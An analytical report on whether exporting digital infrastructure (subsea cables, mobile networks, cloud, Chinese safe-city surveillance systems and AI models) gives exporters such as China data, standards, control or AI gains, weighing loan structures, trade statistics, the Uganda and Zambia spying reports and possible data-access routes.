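# Exported digital infrastructure as a source of data, influence and control over AI

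## What is exported, who pays for it and what influence would mean

Digital infrastructure is the equipment and services that carry, store and process a country's data: cables, mobile networks, data centres, street cameras and, lately, AI models. Most countries buy at least some of it abroad, often on credit, from a small number of suppliers. Two of the exporting countries, China and the United States, also build the world's leading AI models, so the old question of whether supplying infrastructure gives the supplier power over the buyer now applies to AI as well.

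In these projects, the exporter is the country whose firms or banks supply the system, and the host country receives it. The vendor is the company that makes and installs the equipment. The operator runs the system from day to day, and may be the vendor, a national phone company or a police force. Arguments about influence often go wrong by overlooking whether the vendor is also the operator, because a vendor that installs equipment and leaves has much less access than one that stays to run it.

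Most of the literature concerns China, and a good deal of it comes from American think tanks that want Washington to compete harder. *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025), whose aim is clear from its title, draws on fieldwork in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia and more than 40 interviews. It is a rich source of facts, but its inferences from them call for more caution.

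### The layers, from the seabed up

Subsea cables carry nearly all the data that passes between continents. Four companies build most of them: SubCom of the United States, NEC of Japan, Alcatel Submarine Networks of France and HMN Technologies of China, formerly Huawei Marine Networks. HMN built nearly one in five new cables between 2020 and 2024, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon, but it accounts for only 7 percent of the total on the seabed. The research firm TeleGeography expects that share to shrink. Builders rarely own the cables. Groups of telecom companies usually finance and run them, but the big American technology companies have joined in, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now own or lease almost half of the world's subsea capacity.

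A mobile network has a radio access network (the antennas and base stations that phones connect to) and a core, which identifies subscribers and routes their traffic. A vendor such as Huawei or Ericsson normally supplies the equipment, and a separate national phone company owns and runs it. In many countries the state is a shareholder in that company. The vendor stays involved for years because the equipment needs software updates and repairs. For example, the Italian operator Wind Tre's current agreement with Ericsson for its core network runs from 2026 to 2032.

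No American company sells complete mobile networks on a large scale. Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung, in order of market share, together held 96 percent of the radio access market in the first half of 2026 (Shabeer, 2026, *Ericsson vs Nokia vs Huawei vs Samsung vs ZTE*). American firms such as Cisco and Qualcomm sell parts of these networks, mainly routers and chips.

Huawei's lead in telecom equipment depends heavily on which countries are counted. The market research firm Dell'Oro put Huawei's share at 31 percent worldwide in the first half of 2025, but at 21 percent excluding China, not far ahead of Nokia's 17 percent (TelecomLead, *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*, 2025). Excluding North America instead, where Huawei can hardly sell, raises its share for 2025 to 41 percent, which is easy to mistake for a worldwide figure (TelecomLead, *Global Telecom Equipment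 Market Rebounds in 2025 with 4% Growth*). The share outside China is the relevant one for influence abroad. Dell'Oro estimates that Huawei and Cisco gained share outside China in the first half of 2026, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points (IEEE ComSoc, *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates*, 2026).

The ranking is reversed for data centres and cloud services. A cloud company builds or leases the data centre, owns and runs the servers, and rents storage and processing by the hour to customers in the host country, so one foreign firm is vendor, owner and operator. Three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) took 61 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Alibaba had 4 percent.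 These figures include the firms' home markets, and Chinese providers are stronger in some countries than the world total suggests. Chilukuri and Scanlon find that they run most of the cloud regions (clusters of data centres that serve one area) in Indonesia and Singapore, though this is a count of sites, not capacity. Governments also commission their own data centres. Huawei built one at Konza in Kenya with money from a Chinese state bank, and a Kenyan state agency owns it.

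Chinese vendors are strongest in camera systems. They sell safe city systems as packages that link street cameras, analysis software and a police command centre, normally operated by the police or an emergency service. Two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, make about 60 percent of the surveillance cameras sold worldwide, but the finished systems often combine Chinese and foreign components. Chilukuri and Scanlon visited a surveillance company in São Paulo whose cameras combined Chinese hardware with American chips and American AI software. Counts of whole systems are unreliable. Chilukuri and Scanlon credit Huawei with 160 smart cities in one passage and with services in more than 700 cities in another.

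AI models run on this infrastructure. The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, keeps it on servers the developer controls, and users send their questions there. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a ministry or company in the host country can run it on its own machines and send nothing back. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, has adopted a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for its own data centres. Huawei sells something in between, a box containing its chips, a model and the software to run it, which is installed on the customer's premises. American companies make the most capable models, while the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. This split makes each country's share of use hard to state, because app downloads favour closed services and miss every copy of an open model run by someone other than its developer.

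| Layer and measure | Chinese firms | US firms | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsea cables, share of total built | HMN 7% | US and allied firms together over 90% | 2025 | Chilukuri and Scanlon |
| Telecom equipment, worldwide | Huawei 31%, ZTE 10% | Cisco 4% | First half of 2025 | TelecomLead |
| Telecom equipment, outside China | Huawei 21%, ZTE 4% | Cisco 6% | First half of 2025 | TelecomLead |
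| Cloud infrastructure, worldwide | Alibaba 4%, Huawei and Tencent about 1% each | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle 4% | Third quarter of 2026 | Haranas |
| Surveillance cameras, share of sales | Hikvision and Dahua 60% | No comparable figure | 2025 | Chilukuri and Scanlon |
| AI chat services, total downloads | DeepSeek 125 million | ChatGPT 910 million | July 2025 | Chilukuri and Scanlon |

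### How a tied loan works

A tied loan is one that the borrower must spend on goods or services from the lender's country. The main Chinese lenders are the Export-Import Bank of China (China Exim Bank) and the China Development Bank. Both are policy banks, which are state-owned banks that lend for government purposes. Contracts differ, but a typical deal works roughly as follows.

1. A ministry in the host country wants a system, say a national fibre network. Often the vendor has already suggested the project and sketched the design. The two sign a commercial contract that takes effect only if the financing comes through.
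2. The host government applies to the policy bank for a loan, usually with the support of the Chinese embassy.
3. The bank assesses the project and signs a loan agreement with the host's finance ministry. The agreement fixes the interest, the years before repayment begins and the tie itself. China Exim Bank typically requires that at least half of the goods come from Chinese vendors. A state insurer, Sinosure, may cover the bank against default.
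4. The vendor delivers and installs the equipment and bills the ministry. Once the ministry approves the bill, the bank pays the vendor directly, so that much of the money never passes through the host country at all.
5. The host repays the bank, with interest, over many years. It owes the money even if the network earns less than the vendor promised.

In Ghana, China Exim Bank offered $200 million in credit for a safe city system with 8,400 cameras, two data centres and an analysis platform. If all of such a loan were spent on goods and the usual minimum applied, at least $100 million would go to Chinese vendors. A loan of the same size in Kenya helped pay for a national cloud facility, a government network and a public safety centre. Such loans mattered a great deal to Huawei. Chilukuri and Scanlon report that Chinese banks lent $14.8 billion for 99 Huawei projects between 1997 and 2019,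 about $150 million each, and that the two policy banks made 81 of the loans.

The US Export-Import Bank also ties its financing, through content requirements, but on a much smaller scale. According to Chilukuri and Scanlon, Chinese export credit agencies provided $39 billion in 2022, about 14 times the American figure.

In private investment, a company spends its own money in the host country, owns what it builds and recovers the cost from customers. When Microsoft opens a cloud region in Indonesia, the Indonesian treasury borrows nothing, but Microsoft owns the servers. In an ordinary sale, the buyer owns the equipment once it has paid for it. The British operator Virgin Media O2, for example, set aside £700 million for work on its mobile network in 2026, with Nokia and Ericsson as suppliers. Each arrangement gives the exporter a different kind of influence. After a tied loan, a state bank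 is the host's creditor (later sections cover the terms of these loans and what happens on default). After an investment, a foreign company can switch the infrastructure off. After a sale, the exporter's influence comes mostly from the host's need for updates and spare parts.

Sources disagree on how much of China's digital export business depends on state loans. Thibaut (2026), in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, writes that state-led financing dominates. Chilukuri and Scanlon cite an estimate by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that only about 10 percent of projects between 2015 and 2022 had direct state-backed loans. Both could be right, because the estimate counts projects, and policy banks prefer large ones that a single company would struggle to finance. A few loans may therefore account for much of the money, but nobody has published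 the figures that would settle the question.

### The Digital Silk Road, 2015 to 2026

Since 2013 China has financed and built roads, ports, railways and power stations abroad under a programme called the Belt and Road Initiative. In 2015 the Chinese government added a digital part, the Digital Silk Road, in a policy paper. In 2017, at China's World Internet Conference, Laos, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Thailand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates joined China in signing a statement on digital cooperation. By 2019 Chinese officials were presenting the Digital Silk Road as an initiative in its own right.

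China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, oversees the Belt and Road, but no single body runs the Digital Silk Road, and the Chinese government has not published a list of its members or a budget for it. Chilukuri and Scanlon count 16 countries that have signed a memorandum on the Digital Silk Road, compared with at least 146 for the Belt and Road, and none of the 16 has signed since 2020. Thibaut counts 17 at the start of 2024 and notes that the public lists are incomplete.

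Estimates of the money vary even more. Thibaut cites $200 billion in pledges by 2018, $17 billion in completed projects from 2013 to 2019, and $74 billion in commitments and financing by 2021. These figures measure different things, because a pledge is not a disbursement and each source defines "digital" differently. Companies have also applied the label loosely. Tencent and Alibaba have both described investments in Southeast Asia as Digital Silk Road projects to gain political support, although the plans largely predated the label. Chilukuri and Scanlon use the widest definition, which covers any state-enabled spread of Chinese digital technology and so includes much of what Huawei sells abroad. A total for Chinese spending on the Digital Silk Road is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition produced it.

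China has more clearly changed how it pays for these exports. Overseas lending by the two policy banks under the Belt and Road, including for digital projects, fell by 86 percent between 2016 and 2024. Several host countries were struggling with debt, and Beijing was short of money at home. From 2019 the American campaign against Huawei also made an official Chinese label a handicap in bidding, and national policy documents mentioned the Digital Silk Road less often. Provincial governments carried on, issuing 42 planning documents in 2021 alone. That year President Xi Jinping called for projects that were "small yet smart", and companies took over more of the cost. In 2020 Alibaba was the largest private Belt and Road investor, with 1.3 percent of the total. By 2023 private companies made nearly 60 percent of the investment. That last figure covers all sectors, and one of the leading investors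 was the battery maker CATL, so it is evidence that private companies now pay for more of the investment, but not that digital projects have boomed.

But the Chinese state has not withdrawn. After a Belt and Road summit in October 2023, Xi told each policy bank to set up a new lending window of about $48 billion. At the summit he spoke of moving from "hard" to "soft" connectivity, which in practice has meant online services, training and AI governance alongside cables and base stations. Fourteen developing countries signed a digital cooperation initiative with China that year, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. In early 2026 Thibaut could still find no agreed list of participants. The United States gained a named programme of its own in July 2025, when an executive order called for American companies to propose complete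 packages of AI technology for export.

### Four claims and three grades of evidence

When people say that an exporter gains influence, they may mean that it gets data, sets standards, gains control or improves its AI. Writers on the subject tend to shift from one of these claims to another, though each requires different evidence and any of them could be true while the others are false.

Exported equipment gives the exporting country data only if somebody there can access information that belongs to people or institutions in the host country, and actually reads or copies it.

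An exporter sets standards when others have to follow its technical specifications. This can happen formally, by agreement in a body such as the International Telecommunication Union, or because most installed equipment already works that way. Neither route requires access to anyone's data. Huawei can earn royalties on a patent that the 5G standard depends on, even in a country where Nokia built the entire network.

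Control means that the exporter can get the host to do something it would otherwise refuse, for example by threatening to withhold credit, spare parts or a service. A creditor may have this power without seeing any of the host's data, and access to the data does not by itself give an exporter control.

The claim about AI is that exports improve the exporter's models. They could do so by bringing in data from abroad, but also by bringing in sales revenue. Huawei earned nearly $50 billion outside China in 2024 and spent about $25 billion on research and development. The foreign revenue would help its AI work even if the company received no foreign data.

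Chilukuri and Scanlon write that the Chinese firm CloudWalk agreed to build a facial recognition system for Zimbabwe, obtained access to the country's database of faces in exchange, and so strengthened its algorithms. They give no accuracy figures from before and after CloudWalk obtained access. Their account treats an agreement, a transfer of data and a technical improvement as one event, but the contract could exist without the data leaving Zimbabwe, and the data could reach China without improving the product.

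Evidence for each claim falls into one of three grades. The lowest shows only that the exporter could do what is claimed, because it has the access or legal power, or because the host country depends on it. The middle grade documents that the exporter did it, with a date, a place and a source that others can check. The highest is a measured effect, meaning a change in the host country or in the exporter's technology that would not have happened otherwise.

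An American case illustrates the difference between a capability, an act and an effect. In March 2025 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite internet service, wrote that Ukraine's whole front line would collapse if he switched Starlink off. That is strong evidence of a capability, since it comes from the person who has it. A shutdown ordered to extract a concession would be a documented act. If Kyiv then conceded something it had been refusing, that would be an effect. The grades measure how much is known, not how much is at stake, so a defence ministry may reasonably plan around a capability that nobody has ever used.

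Measured effects are the hardest evidence to find, and even a good statistical study may not establish one. Thibaut describes work by Damian Raess, Wanlin Ren and Patrick Wagner, who found that countries with more commercial finance from China vote with it more often in the UN General Assembly. This association is evidence about influence, but the finance covers dams and ports as well as networks, and China may prefer to lend to governments that already agree with it.

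## Surveillance systems sold abroad: who buys them and who runs them

Safe city systems have probably raised more fears of foreign control than any other Chinese digital export, because their purpose is to watch people. The host country's police normally operate them, but some forces rely on the vendor's engineers every day.

### From the camera to the command centre

Contracts vary, but the vendor usually designs the system and its engineers install the cameras. The host country's police or interior ministry normally decides which places to watch. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2020), Steven Feldstein, an American scholar of digital surveillance who used to work on Africa at the State Department, quotes Huawei's figures for Nairobi of 1,800 high-definition cameras and another 200 for traffic.

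Video from the cameras travels over fibre or a mobile network to servers in a data centre. A national phone company or state agency normally runs the network, and the police or another state body controls the recordings. But if the host country lacks people trained to administer the servers, the vendor's staff may do it for years.

Software on the servers then looks for faces and number plates. It converts each face into a string of numbers, which it compares with those for the faces on a watchlist. The police decide who is on the list. The vendor supplies the software, and its engineers usually set how close a match must be to trigger an alert. Some of the technology comes from other companies. Huawei's safe city partners have included Johnson Controls of the United States and iOmniscient, an Australian maker of video analysis software.

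Alerts and live video go to a command centre, where officers watch screens and send out patrols. Nairobi's centre supports 195 police stations and more than 9,000 officers. The vendor's staff return to train officers, repair faults and update the software, and in some countries they have desks in the building. An engineer who can log in to repair a server can often read what is on it. This problem arose with the police system in Lahore, which the next section covers.

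### Counting the deals

The most detailed statistics on this trade come from the April 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues. They started from the bibliography of a 2019 report by Feldstein, which had 1,300 references covering 75 importing countries. A program downloaded each source and extracted the exporter, importer, year and company. A research assistant then checked whether each source described a sale and found that only 313 did.

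The economists next searched the websites of every firm in the report and news about those firms. That added 15,351 sources and brought the total to 1,377 deals. A report on surveillance states might have favoured certain companies, so they repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI firms listed in a financial database.

The dataset contains 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China made the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Together they made fewer than 30 percent of the total. China had a clearer lead in smart city systems, with 158 deals to second-placed Germany's 124, and in the number of countries it sold to. It sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, while the United States sold to 57.

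Does China sell disproportionately to undemocratic governments? A simple count could mislead, because autocracies tend to be poorer and China might sell them more advanced technology of every kind. The economists therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robots and drones, using customs data. In simplified form, their equation for Chinese exports is:

chance of a sale = a + b₁ × autocracy + b₂ × surveillance AI + b₃ × (autocracy × surveillance AI) + controls

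"Autocracy" equals 1 if the buyer scores below 7 on the Polity index, which grades political systems from −10 to 10, and 0 otherwise, so it includes weak democracies. "Surveillance AI" equals 1 for that technology and 0 for the other goods. The controls always include the buyer's GDP and its distance from the exporter. The first coefficient, b₁, measures how much more likely China is to sell the other goods to an autocracy than to a mature democracy. The coefficient on the interaction term, b₃, measures how much wider that gap is for surveillance AI.

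For Chinese sales, b₁ is −0.004, which is close to zero, and b₃ is 0.222. China was therefore about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a comparable mature democracy, and its sales of other goods showed no such pattern. For American sales, b₃ is −0.015, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Estimated bias towards autocracies and weak democracies (standard error) | Chinese sales | US sales |
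|---|---|---|
| All surveillance AI deals | 0.222 (0.103) | −0.015 (0.077) |
| All deals, allowing for aid from the exporter | 0.218 (0.106) | 0.007 (0.079) |
| Smart city deals only | 0.243 (0.106) | 0.023 (0.081) |
| Deals up to 2017 only | 0.166 (0.099) | −0.230 (0.104) |

The standard error on the main Chinese estimate gives a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 42 percentage points, so there is decent evidence of a bias, but its size is very uncertain. The customs data are also a limited measure, because the categories are broad and China appears to sell something in most of them to nearly every country. This leaves little room for a political bias to appear in the other goods.

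The row for deals up to 2017 shows that American sales already leaned towards mature democracies and Chinese sales leaned the other way. IBM, Microsoft and Google have each restricted sales of this kind, but the first restrictions came from Microsoft in 2018, so Chinese firms filling the gap they left would not explain the earlier difference.

Beraja and colleagues tested whether countries buy China's cameras because they already receive its money. They controlled for the total aid each country received from China and let its effect differ for surveillance AI. The bias barely changed, and countries with more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy. This suggests that aid in general doesn't drive the sales, but it doesn't show whether a particular loan paid for a particular system, because the variable covers aid for everything from clinics to roads.

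The bias looks less dramatic in the averages behind the regression. On average, an autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 surveillance AI purchases, including 2.2 from China and 0.8 from the United States. A mature democracy made 18.2, including 1.6 from China and 2.4 from the United States. Mature democracies bought more partly because they are richer, and even the less democratic governments made about three quarters of their purchases outside China.

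Purchases from China also coincide with unrest. The economists used a database of news reports to count protests, violence, threats and similar events in each country and year. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the country's chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that year was about 7 percentage points higher, or nearly 10 after further controls. They found no similar rise in the surrounding years, in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. This fits the idea that governments buy when they feel threatened. But the 7-point estimate is only borderline statistically significant, and yearly data don't show whether the unrest or the purchase came first when both happened in the same year.

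Autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance systems during unrest tended to hold less free and fair elections by the end of the period. Beraja and colleagues suggest that both the purchases and the decline may result from a government's effort to tighten its hold on power, and they do not claim that the systems caused the decline. Purchases of American systems were associated with a similar, though less precisely estimated, decline, so the pattern may have more to do with the buyers than with anything specific to China.

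The dataset relies on announcements, so it misses secret sales, and American firms may be less likely than Chinese ones to publicize business with dictators. The comparisons between China and the rest of the world still hold when the economists exclude the United States. A contract for one building counts as much as a contract for a whole city. The economists know the value of only about 5 percent of the deals. Among those, the median is $22.5 million for Chinese contracts and $21.5 million for the rest. They have no data on who operated the systems or whether any recordings went back to the exporter.

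### Uganda and Zambia

*Huawei Technicians Helped African Governments Spy on Political Opponents* (Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin, 2019), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, provides the most detailed account of what a vendor's staff may do after the sale. It draws on classified police documents and interviews with more than a dozen senior security officials.

In Uganda, the buyer seems to have taken the initiative. In 2017, President Yoweri Museveni faced protests over his plan to abolish the presidential age limit, and told his police chief to ask the Chinese government for help with surveillance. Dozens of officers went to Beijing for training and then to Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, accompanied by an official from the Chinese embassy. At Huawei's suggestion, another group visited Algiers to study a video surveillance system there.

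In May 2018 Uganda signed a $126 million safe city contract with Huawei. It paid $16.3 million up front and borrowed $104 million from Standard Chartered, a British bank, rather than from a Chinese policy bank. Huawei sent technicians to train the cyber unit at police headquarters in Kampala.

That December the unit received an order to read the private messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star and opposition member of parliament. It had spyware modelled on Pegasus, a product of the Israeli firm NSO Group, but six officers tried for days and failed. According to the Ugandan officials, Huawei's technicians used the spyware, which another company had made, to get into Wine's WhatsApp group within two days. The police learned that Wine planned to have 11 opposition politicians speak at a concert, and arrested dozens of people. The street cameras apparently played no part in the operation.

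In Zambia, Huawei built a data centre at the telecom regulator, where a government "Cybercrime Crack Squad" had its offices. Two Zambian officials told Parkinson and colleagues that Huawei employed about half of the centre's 40 staff. In April 2019, after the president's office ordered action against critical news sites, Huawei employees reportedly found the phone numbers of a group of bloggers through their Facebook pages, used another firm's spyware to locate the phones and guided the police to them. China Exim Bank financed most of the $440 million first phase of the national technology programme that Huawei was carrying out.

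Huawei denied all of this, saying it had never engaged in hacking and had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" to do so. It also said it had never sold a safe city system in Zambia or worked with the cybercrime squad, but Feldstein lists Zambia among nine African countries with safe city systems developed by Chinese firms, particularly Huawei. The Ugandan and Zambian governments also rejected the story, as SecurityWeek reported in *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents*, and the Chinese embassy in Kampala called it fake news.

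These denials are harder to accept for Zambia than for Uganda. The Ugandan account relies on unnamed officials, police documents that identified the engineers, and screenshots of Wine's messages. In Zambia, the ruling party had already announced on Facebook that police working with Huawei experts had tracked down the bloggers. Its spokesman then told the *Journal* on the record that the regulator worked with Huawei against people who spread "fake news".

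If the reporters' account is right, Huawei employees helped two African governments spy on their own citizens. The reporters found no evidence that anyone had spied for Beijing. They also did not find that Huawei's executives in China knew of the operations, or that anything peculiar to Huawei's equipment made them possible. The charge is serious, but people who cite the investigation often confuse it with one of Chinese espionage.

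### Kenya, Laos and Myanmar

Huawei says its Nairobi system has significantly raised police efficiency and detention rates, but this claim comes from its own advertising. Jili, a Harvard researcher who studies the Nairobi system, writes in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* (2025) that such systems often fail to deliver the promised security, and that officials treat the failure as a reason to buy more technology. The vendor therefore gets repeat business whether or not its systems work.

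Jili also argues that a state that buys surveillance to strengthen itself may end up weaker, because it has in effect outsourced part of its policing to a foreign company. This is plausible where the police cannot run the system alone. But Jili gives no example of Huawei overruling Kenyan officers or refusing them a service, so the argument shows that the police depend on the company but not that it controls them.

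There is much less evidence from Asia. Beraja and colleagues' dataset includes a 2015 sale by Huawei to Laos, based on a Huawei case study called "Safe City Service Brings the Future to Laos". One of their sample news items on unrest reports that Laotian police arrested eight activists who were planning to protest against land grabs and dams, but nothing in the dataset connects the arrests to Huawei's cameras.

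The source cited for Myanmar is a Reuters report from March 2021, published weeks after the army seized power, about fears of a "digital dictatorship". It is cited as an example of repression that observers feared, not as proof that it took place. Myanmar still illustrates the risk that a surveillance system bought with good intentions will pass to whoever takes over the government.

### Spending in eleven African countries

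In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research body, published a survey of safe city systems in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The 11 governments had spent at least $2 billion, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. The true total is higher, because the researchers found no figures for two countries and incomplete figures for the other nine.

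Autocracy does not easily explain Mauritius's purchases. The country is one of Africa's established democracies, and it spent around $350 for each of its roughly 1.3 million people, compared with about $2 per person in Nigeria.

Nyabiage reported in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries in the study. This is less striking because the study set out to map Chinese systems. South Korean, Israeli and American firms also sell in these markets, but the researchers concluded that the vast majority of the large systems were Chinese.

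The researchers found that much of the money came from Chinese banks as tied loans. Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes the lenders as private banks, but China Exim Bank, the main lender in Zambia, is state-owned. Some buyers of Chinese systems borrowed elsewhere. Uganda, for example, took a loan from Standard Chartered, a British bank.

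The survey is critical of how governments use the systems, but the strength of its evidence varies. It found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* reports that almost none of the countries had laws specifically covering public cameras, facial recognition or AI. In Mozambique, the researchers found cameras in places where the political opposition is concentrated, which may indicate political surveillance. Government critics in Zimbabwe fear that facial recognition singles them out, though this is weaker evidence than a documented arrest would be.

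### The charge of exporting authoritarianism

The strong version of this charge is that China uses surveillance technology to spread its own system of government. Adrian Shahbaz of Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, made this argument to Woodhams (2019) in *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech*. He said Chinese authorities were selling politicians the tools to control their societies, along with a vision of a stable state that never has to share power with its citizens.

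Feldstein took a similar view in August 2019, when he said the *Journal*'s findings suggested that Chinese companies were pushing a surveillance agenda and not just doing business. When he testified to Congress's China commission nine months later, he still thought that an authoritarian mindset accompanied Chinese exports and encouraged repression, but much of his evidence concerned the buyers.

Feldstein counted 13 African countries with advanced surveillance technology, ranging from liberal democracies such as Ghana and Botswana to Morocco, which he classed as a closed autocracy. The democratic governments bought it mainly to fight crime. They chose Chinese suppliers because their prices were low, partly because of state subsidies, and because they sent salespeople. In states with disciplined security forces and a record of repression, such as Egypt, the tools made repression more effective.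 They made much less difference where the police lacked the analysts to use the information.

In 2020 Feldstein thought that safe cities were probably not yet a major instrument of repression in Africa. Most governments relied on cruder methods, such as arresting journalists or shutting down the internet. The spending that the Institute of Development Studies has since uncovered suggests that this judgement is out of date about the scale of these systems. It may still be right about their effect, because a government can spend a great deal on cameras without having enough trained people to use them.

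Companies from democracies also sell to repressive governments. Ethiopia is the best example because its ties to China were so strong. If Chinese infrastructure brought Chinese methods with it, one would expect to see them there. Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, reports that Ethiopia received almost half of the $6.8 billion that China lent for African communications between 2000 and 2016, and that ZTE and Huawei used the money to build up the country's national network.

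The US National Security Agency trained Ethiopian intelligence officers to intercept online communications, under a programme that began in 2002. Ethiopia also bought FinSpy, a program for breaking into computers, from an Anglo-German supplier, and spyware from the Italian firm Hacking Team. It used the Hacking Team spyware against journalists and opposition leaders abroad. A former head of the Ethiopian agency in charge of such work told Feldstein that it had looked for the best technology in Israel, Italy, Germany, America and China. He had an obvious interest in denying Chinese influence, but independent research supports his account of the European purchases.

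Gagliardone concludes that China has mostly provided what African governments asked for rather than imposing a model of its own. He doesn't think this makes the exports harmless, because official Chinese support goes to governments, not to private companies or civil society, and so strengthens whoever is already in power. This criticism is more persuasive than the stronger claim that Beijing plans to change other countries' political systems, because it holds even if no such plan exists.

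*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) examined whether transfers of Huawei technology led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, website blocking and arrests for online content. It used generalized synthetic control, a statistical method that uses data from countries that received no transfers to estimate what would have happened in a recipient country without one. The effect depended on the political institutions a country already had.

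*Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford University research centre, reports that the transfers did not systematically increase repression in democracies. However, in countries such as India, where elected leaders have weakened the institutions that restrain them, governments seemed more likely to shut down the internet or monitor the media, though not to block websites or arrest people for what they posted. These findings come closer to a measured effect than the trade data do, but they concern how governments treat their citizens, not China's power over those governments.

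Jili cites research that regime type is a poor predictor of who buys Chinese surveillance technology, whereas Beraja and colleagues find a clear bias toward autocracies. These findings can both be true, because an autocracy can be more likely to buy than a democracy of similar wealth even though many democracies buy too, as Mauritius and Ghana have. Knowing that a country is autocratic therefore helps predict whether it will buy, but not reliably.

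### Who gains control

In the most detailed cases, the host government gained control over its own citizens. The orders to find Wine and the Zambian bloggers came from the presidents' offices, and local police made the arrests. According to the *Journal*, Huawei's technicians worked as hired experts for the host. Nobody has shown that they chose the targets or that Beijing asked them to.

The exporter gained customers that would struggle to run the systems without its help. A member of the Zambian squad said his colleagues had "nowhere near the expertise" of Huawei's staff. In Uganda, officials said Huawei's representatives stopped attending technical briefings after the *Journal* sent the company its questions. Huawei was presumably protecting its reputation, but the episode suggests that a vendor could easily weaken a surveillance unit by withdrawing its engineers.

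A president facing an election might take the possible withdrawal of the engineers seriously, but none of the accounts of these cases includes a threat to withdraw them unless the host made some concession. The dependence is also limited, because Uganda was already buying spyware elsewhere, and a government that loses its Chinese technicians can hire others, though perhaps not in time for the election.

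## How an exporter could reach the data, and what has been documented

If the reports from Uganda and Zambia are right, Huawei's engineers read people's messages for the governments that had hired them. Engineers with that kind of access could also copy data for their own government. An exporter has several other ways to reach a host country's data, and some of them don't need the vendor's help.

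### Five routes to the data

The most ordinary route is remote maintenance. The vendor's engineers often update and repair the system over the internet from their own country. Because a fault could be anywhere in the system, their accounts tend to have broad permissions, often enough to copy what is on a server. An update can also add functions that the buyer never ordered.

A company that administers a data centre or cloud service has more access than one that only repairs the machines, because its staff control them all the time.

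Data can also leave with the host's consent. A contract may let the vendor take samples for testing or to improve its products. CloudWalk's reported agreement with Zimbabwe allowed this for facial data. The officials who sign may not realise how much such a clause covers.

The exporter's government can also order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data. The company can hand over only data it holds or can reach, so how much the government can get depends largely on whether the vendor also operates the infrastructure.

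Finally, spies can break in. A vendor might help them by leaving a backdoor. New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019) explains that a security flaw is a backdoor only if somebody put it there on purpose and somebody knows about it and can use it. The code alone rarely shows whether a flaw was deliberate. Hackers can also break in without a backdoor. In 2024 American officials said that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other US phone companies, whose networks contain little or no Huawei equipment.

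Host countries can protect their data mainly by encrypting it, running the system with their own staff, and auditing the equipment, login records and outgoing network traffic. Each protection works well against some routes to the data and badly against others.

| Route | Encryption | Operation by the host's own staff | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote maintenance | Protects messages that only sender and recipient can decrypt, but not data the server has to read | Prevents unsupervised access if local staff make the repairs or watch each session | Can reveal copying if the vendor cannot alter the login records |
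| Running a data centre or cloud | Protects stored files if only the customer has the key, but usually not data during processing | Closes the route, unless the vendor keeps remote access | Weak if the operator keeps the records |
| Data-sharing clauses | No protection, because the host supplies readable data | No protection, because local staff carry out the contract | Shows whether the vendor took more than the contract allows |
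| Legal orders | Makes content useless to the company, but leaves account details and connection records | Works if the company keeps no access | Little help, because such orders are usually secret |
| Covert intrusion | Limits what a thief can read, unless the encryption itself is weak | Little help on its own | The best chance of detection, through checks on outgoing traffic |

Encryption is least useful for the systems in the previous section. Software needs unencrypted images to match faces to a watchlist, so a safe city system has a server with readable video on it. The security of that video depends mainly on who can log in to the server.

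### What the law obliges a company to do

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand this cooperation. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests, but the law doesn't require a court to approve a demand or give companies a way to contest one.

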